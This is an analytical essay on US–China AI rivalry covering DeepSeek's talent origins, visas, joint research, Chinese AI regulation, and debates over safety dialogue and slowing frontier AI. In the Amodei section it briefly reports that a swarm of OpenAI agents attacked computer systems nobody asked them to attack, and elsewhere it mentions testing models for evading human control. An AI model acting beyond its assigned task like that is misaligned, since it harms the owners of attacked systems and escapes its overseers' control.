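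China might also have produced strong models without people like Yang. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the careers of researchers credited on five papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025. It has career records for 201 of the 223 researchers. Of these, 111 had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just a year. An update to the study (Hoover Institution, 2026) added two later papers and had similar results. Of 271 researchers with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and 70.3 percent of those who had moved between countries ended up in China.

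Zegart and Johnston conclude that American universities have become stepping stones for talent that then benefits China. Their data can't support that as a general claim, because they started with the staff of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and traced their earlier careers. Most of the American-trained researchers in such a sample would be expected to have ended up in China. The sample excludes people such as a Chinese graduate of Stanford who went to work for OpenAI.

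The career records, which come from the open research catalog OpenAlex, also probably merge some people's profiles, because many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Latin letters. The American institutions listed as current affiliations of DeepSeek authors include Boston Children's Hospital and a health company in Florida, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. The records also show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which doesn't match the usual account of his career. Such errors would mostly add foreign employers to careers spent in China, so the real share of researchers who never left is probably higher than Zegart and Johnston report. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China.

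A Chinese company close to the AI frontier could recruit most of its researchers from Chinese universities, so China now depends less on American graduate schools than it did when Li Zhifei was at Johns Hopkins.

### Student visas and espionage

Sheehan anticipated this when he discussed visas at the book's launch, in the Pandaily recording. He rejected both Senator Marco Rubio's description of Chinese students as weapons and the opposite view that any restriction would end American innovation. He thought that cutting off the flow of students 10 or 15 years earlier would have harmed the United States but probably also held China back a lot. By 2019, China's best universities had improved so much that having all those students "stuck back in China" might help China more, though he called this an open question. DeepSeek's staff are some evidence that he was right to doubt that visa limits would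 still hold China back.

The case for restrictions is partly about theft. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that many people in Silicon Valley fear Chinese nationals could pass companies' secrets to the Chinese government. Metz and Tan call these fears "not unfounded" and cite a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging systems in early 2023. But that example involves a hacker rather than an employee, and they don't connect the hacker to China.

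A better argument for caution doesn't depend on a proven case. A single employee with access to a lab's training methods could steal work that cost billions of dollars, and a government could coerce even a loyal employee by threatening their parents. When the potential loss is this large, even a very small chance of it might justify keeping some people away from some work.

Sheehan argues that the benefits of hiring and working with Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk. The talent counts support him on the benefits, since about 35 percent of the authors at US institutions in 2025 were of Chinese origin. But they don't measure the risk, so "far outweigh" remains a judgment. His argument is stronger against broad visa bans than against security rules inside companies. A ban on graduate students would exclude them years before most could access trade secrets, whereas limits on who can see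 a lab's most valuable work would protect it from thieves of any nationality.

Much of the pressure on Chinese researchers falls short of a ban. Sheehan and Zhuang describe failed prosecutions and long delays in renewing visas, and they cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. The researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google the same year, partly because Anthropic's leaders had publicly called China a serious security threat. A count like Sheehan and Zhuang's would include him only among those who stayed.

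Beijing also worries about losing AI talent. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that Beijing has restricted overseas travel for AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, much as it does for nuclear scientists. These restrictions may keep some engineers in the country, but they could also make those companies less attractive to work for.

### Papers written together

Sheehan expected ideas to be harder to separate than money or people, and joint papers are the closest measure of shared ideas. Researchers in the US and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Metz and Tan cite a similar ranking by the company alphaXiv, in which Microsoft, which has long had laboratories in China, shared credit with Chinese organizations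 on at least 92 prominent papers.

China and the United States produce far more AI research than anyone else, so they could easily top the ranking of collaborating pairs even if most of their researchers never worked with a foreigner. At NeurIPS 2025, 141 of the 5,290 papers, less than 3 percent, had authors from both countries, according to WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analyzed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019.

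Ideas can cross the Pacific without a joint paper, because anyone can read published research. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, gave The Wire China examples in both directions. Western researchers came up with the neural network design behind today's models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have since changed how others in the industry work. The decline in joint papers since 2019 reflects less direct collaboration, and it may continue. Collaborations often begin between a student and a supervisor, so fewer Chinese students in American laboratories now would mean fewer joint papers years later.

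NeurIPS has since become part of the dispute. In March 2026 its organizers published rules that appeared to bar institutions under US sanctions, including several Chinese companies. They apologized and reversed the rules within four days, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential scientific body, had responded. In its *Statement* (2026), it stopped funding Chinese scholars' attendance at that year's conference and stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists' work. One Chinese scientist who had helped run past reviews said that many of his peers would not submit papers, for fear of damaging their careers.

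Fewer Chinese authors at the 2026 conference could therefore simply mean that Chinese researchers sent their work elsewhere. Anyone who wants to continue the Tracker will need to sample several conferences, including Chinese ones, or follow named researchers over time as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

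## What policy documents and interviews show about AI rivalry

Sheehan ends the book's discussion of AI with questions he leaves open. He asks whether the US government should wall off its top scientists and their breakthroughs from China, or whether a two-way dialogue on safety would make Americans safer. He also asks whether the two countries can avoid an arms race, and whether the students, researchers and entrepreneurs who cross the Pacific can help. When he wrote this in 2019, the median researcher in surveys expected AI that could match people at complex tasks to be about forty years away. Sheehan took the danger seriously anyway, and cited Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who had compared the rush to build such systems to "technology roulette".

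At the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan reads Chinese policy documents and interviews people who help write them. On his website, *About Matt*, he lists this research alongside *The Transpacific Experiment* but doesn't say that one grew out of the other. It is therefore safer to describe the research as continuous with the book than as derived from it.

### How an idea becomes a Chinese rule

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traced the terms and provisions of two regulations back to their origins. One, from 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, and the other, from 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated media. He found that Xi Jinping sets the general direction but that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies supply most of the content, although people outside China often assume that its top leaders dictate its AI rules. He describes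 the process as a funnel with four layers: real-world events, party ideology, public and expert debate, and finally the bureaucracy. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

Article 20 of the recommendation rules is his best-documented case. Most of that regulation deals with what people see online, because the agency that drafted it, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), exists mainly to control online content. Article 20 instead requires companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Chinese sociologists had spent years surveying food-delivery riders, and they often cited American scholars such as Nick Seaver. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long exposé of how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me pushed riders to run red lights. The exposé went viral, and state media joined in the criticism. In July 2021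 seven agencies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm", and a month later the CAC put worker protections into its draft. Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the exposé and the outcry were the reason.

This is strong evidence by the standards of a government that writes its rules in private, because the dates are public and the interviews supply the connection that the dates alone don't show. The American contribution is harder to establish, because if Seaver's ideas reached the regulation, they did so only through several other people.

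The CAC's registry of algorithms has a more direct but less certain American connection. One expert the CAC consulted pointed to a New York City directory of the algorithms that city agencies use, and Sheehan says only that New York may have been an inspiration. A Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had already called for a registry in 2016, and the Chinese government registers everything from published books to the color of people's cars. New York's directory also helps citizens check on their government, while the CAC's registry mostly helps the government check on companies. By 2023 Chinese officials were withholding registration until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made the registry work much like a licensing system.

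So American ideas reach Chinese policymakers, who then decide how to use them. This complicates any exchange on safety, because an American method for testing whether a model behaves as intended could also help a censor. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese rules often combine the two. Under a draft standard from October 2023, more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts would have to be acceptable, and the sensitive subjects include politics and ideology.

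### AI safety in parallel

After Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would look for best practices to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. Two months later, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposed a broader but still modest approach that he calls "AI safety in parallel".

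Sheehan's approach begins with the US and China acting separately. Both keep building more advanced AI, and both reduce its risks because they think their own security requires it, whatever the other does. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made inside each country and treats binding agreements between them as a bonus.

The two countries would then exchange limited information, mainly about new threats and how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Officials would discuss sensitive matters, and nongovernmental "Track II" meetings could cover the rest. Americans have done technical safety research for longer, while Chinese regulators have four years' experience of making companies register and test their models. Sheehan thinks Americans can learn from that experience without copying China's censorship.

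Some of this information could help the other side build stronger systems. Sheehan proposes sharing only what helps safety much more than capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it.

The exchange doesn't depend on trust. The Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but experts who question each other at length can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. Sheehan calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, not its intentions.

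Finally, he argues that the United States should not loosen its export controls on chips in return for Chinese promises about safety, because a government that does safety work as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he would walk away, which sets one limit on the book's "messy engagement".

In the proposal, Sheehan also answers some of the book's questions. He now clearly prefers dialogue to restricting access to American research in general, but he would keep the restrictions on chips. He gives the people who cross the Pacific a smaller role than the book's last question suggested, leaving the main decisions to governments and companies at home.

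### Leaks, verification and the Geneva talks

The 25-and-2 rule is hard to apply because nobody has an agreed unit for safety or capability. If "25 percent safer" means a quarter fewer dangerous failures, ten such techniques with independent effects would cut failures by about 94 percent and raise capability by about 22 percent. This favorable result also assumes that the other side uses the techniques as intended. A test that shows whether a model can help design a pathogen may also show someone how to get that help.

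In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026), who directs Carnegie's China AI work with Sheehan, suggests firmer limits. Neither side would reveal how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, nor would it share specialized biological knowledge that could increase the risk. The US government would also consult AI companies about what is safe to say. These limits reduce the danger of leaks, but they also make the exchange less useful, because a test often depends on the details they exclude. Sheehan's fallback of discussing only general approaches to testing involves the same tradeoff.

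Verification is less of a problem for Sheehan's plan than for a treaty, since neither side promises anything that the other has to check. But he admits that well-informed officials may still fail to act, and a government could send impressive experts to the talks while its companies cut corners. He argues that without information each side will assume that the other is racing recklessly. Talking can only help if he is right about that, but if the Americans assume something milder and then learn that Chinese companies do almost no testing, the talks could make the race worse.

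Singer says that the first official US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. He thinks 2026 is more promising because Chinese institutions have begun to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, now runs its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's.

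Diplomacy on AI has had one clear success. In 2024, after what CNAS (2026) calls "a year of grinding diplomacy", Xi and President Biden agreed that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was simple and neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether detailed talks on testing would succeed.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Neither agreed to slow down. Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting adds little detail. This is close to the modest start Sheehan wanted. Singer and Sheehan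 would both refuse to discuss the chips that Chinese officials asked for in Geneva, so a good early test is whether Beijing now sends people who know how to evaluate a model.

### Amodei's case for keeping a lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also worried about the safety of advanced AI, but he puts more weight on which country is ahead. In September 2026 he called for companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and he gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on safety.

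The American lead matters because safety work takes time. American companies could agree among themselves to slow down, with the government's help, but that would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei wrote that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead that U ...". If Chinese companies are a year behind, American companies can spend about a year on safety before they lose first place, but a one-month lead leaves them hardly any time.

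He therefore asked for tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. With fewer advanced chips, a Chinese company can train fewer large models and run fewer experiments. Distillation partly makes up for this because the company can use the answers of a model that someone else paid to develop. China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies distill American models on an industrial scale, according to ChinaTechNews's *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026).

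In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again asks the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the new incident channel. He also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which is a reason to want the lead even if nobody slows down. Someone who agrees with him could add that giving the lead to a reckless China would be a worse mistake than protecting it from a careful one, because the United States may never regain the lead but would lose only some trade and goodwill by protecting it.

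Having a lead doesn't make anyone slow down. American companies could use that time to build stronger models, and Trump said after the September summit that he still intended to outpace China. Amodei proposes legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Without it, tighter export controls might only help American companies race.

Export controls could also affect how strictly China regulates AI. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy moves between control and growth according to how the country judges its own technological and economic position. If leaders favor growth when they feel behind, as seems likely, holding China back could make its regulators more permissive. Export controls also have a longer-term drawback. Sheehan noted in the book that the threat of cutting off the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei from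 American chips had prompted China to invest more in making its own.

### Rejection and skepticism in China

The official Chinese response to Amodei was hostile. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the talk of danger "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script". Some observers concluded that China had rejected all cooperation on safety.

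Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, think this goes too far. They find that much of China's technology and policy community is skeptical of a slowdown but doesn't reject it outright. Some doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that the plan would work. Even the official attacks were mostly about how he had described China. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the party will always respond to the attack.

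Many Americans had similar doubts. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trump wrote before Xi's visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts told Qi (2026) that both American camps wanted to contain China. That is unfair to Amodei's concern about safety, but his condition for slowing down is that Chinese companies stay behind.

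If Sheehan and Zhuang are right, better terms or new evidence might win some Chinese experts over, but their evidence for this is weaker than Sheehan's evidence about Article 20. They report that some influential members of China's AI policy community have told them in conversation of growing concern about the risks and an interest in slowing down. This shows that some people close to policy hold such views, but not how common the views are or whether Xi or his ministers share them. People who agree to talk to American researchers may also be unusually keen on cooperation. With Article 20, Sheehan could compare what advisers told him with a published regulation, but there is no Chinese rule on slowing down to compare these conversations with. He acknowledges a similar gap in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, where he writes that fears of unemployment have reached senior officials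 "as best as we can tell".

Anyone can check official statements, but they mainly show what a government wants others to hear. The Foreign Ministry handles diplomacy, while Sheehan's earlier study found that other agencies write the AI rules, so the ministry's use of "fearmongering" reveals little about what those regulators think. Reassuring statements deserve the same caution. During the September visit, Xi said that AI must stay under human control, but his statement doesn't commit China to any specific action.

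The evidence since then is mixed. In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though the article didn't call for slowing down. At a Hong Kong forum on December 2, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

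Gao's position is a rejection by any reasonable definition, and he has a formal advisory role. One adviser can't speak for a whole community, but his remarks make it harder to treat the hostile statements as mere diplomacy. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That prediction is plausible but untested.

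### Whether ties help a rival more than they restrain it

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Sheehan and Zhuang's conversations cast some doubt on the claim that China won't slow down. Amodei and Sheehan both challenge the claim that America has to wait for China. Amodei thinks a lead gives American companies room to slow down alone, while Sheehan thinks each country can make its AI safer without slowing down or waiting for the other.

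The Transpacific Experiment counted America's "near stranglehold" on advanced chips among the country's strengths. Sheehan still described a US advantage in July 2026, when he wrote that export controls leave Chinese researchers with far less computing power. He would keep that advantage out of US–China talks on AI safety.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib disagrees with Sheehan about bargaining. Salib argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and he wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China's AI to get both countries to slow down. Sheehan's objection to half-hearted concessions is persuasive for open-ended safety research but weaker for a limit that inspectors could measure, such as the computing power a company uses to train a model. However, nobody yet knows how to do such inspections reliably, and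 Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as "nascent".

Amodei and Sheehan still differ on whether ties with China do more to speed up its AI development than to inform and restrain it. The answer probably depends on the tie. Chips and distillation mostly help a rival build stronger models, while an incident channel, which Amodei supports, mostly provides information. Exchanges about testing are harder to judge, as is the work of Chinese-origin researchers in America, most of whom have stayed. If the American lead is short, even a small leak could use up much of the time Amodei wants for safety. Sheehan can reply that a small leak is worth it if it helps a Chinese company catch a dangerous model before release.

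Nobody has measured either effect, and both Sheehan and Amodei have a stake in the answer. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, and the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative*, which Sheehan and Singer direct, organizes dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Sheehan's case would be much stronger if a Chinese company held back a model because of a test it had learned about in such a dialogue. Amodei's would be stronger if a technique shared for safety turned up in a more powerful Chinese model without the safeguards. Shanghai AI Lab was already getting results similar to Anthropic's before the new official dialogue began, so some knowledge about testing may spread without official talks. If so, the talks would improve safety less than Sheehan hopes, but they would also reveal less new information.
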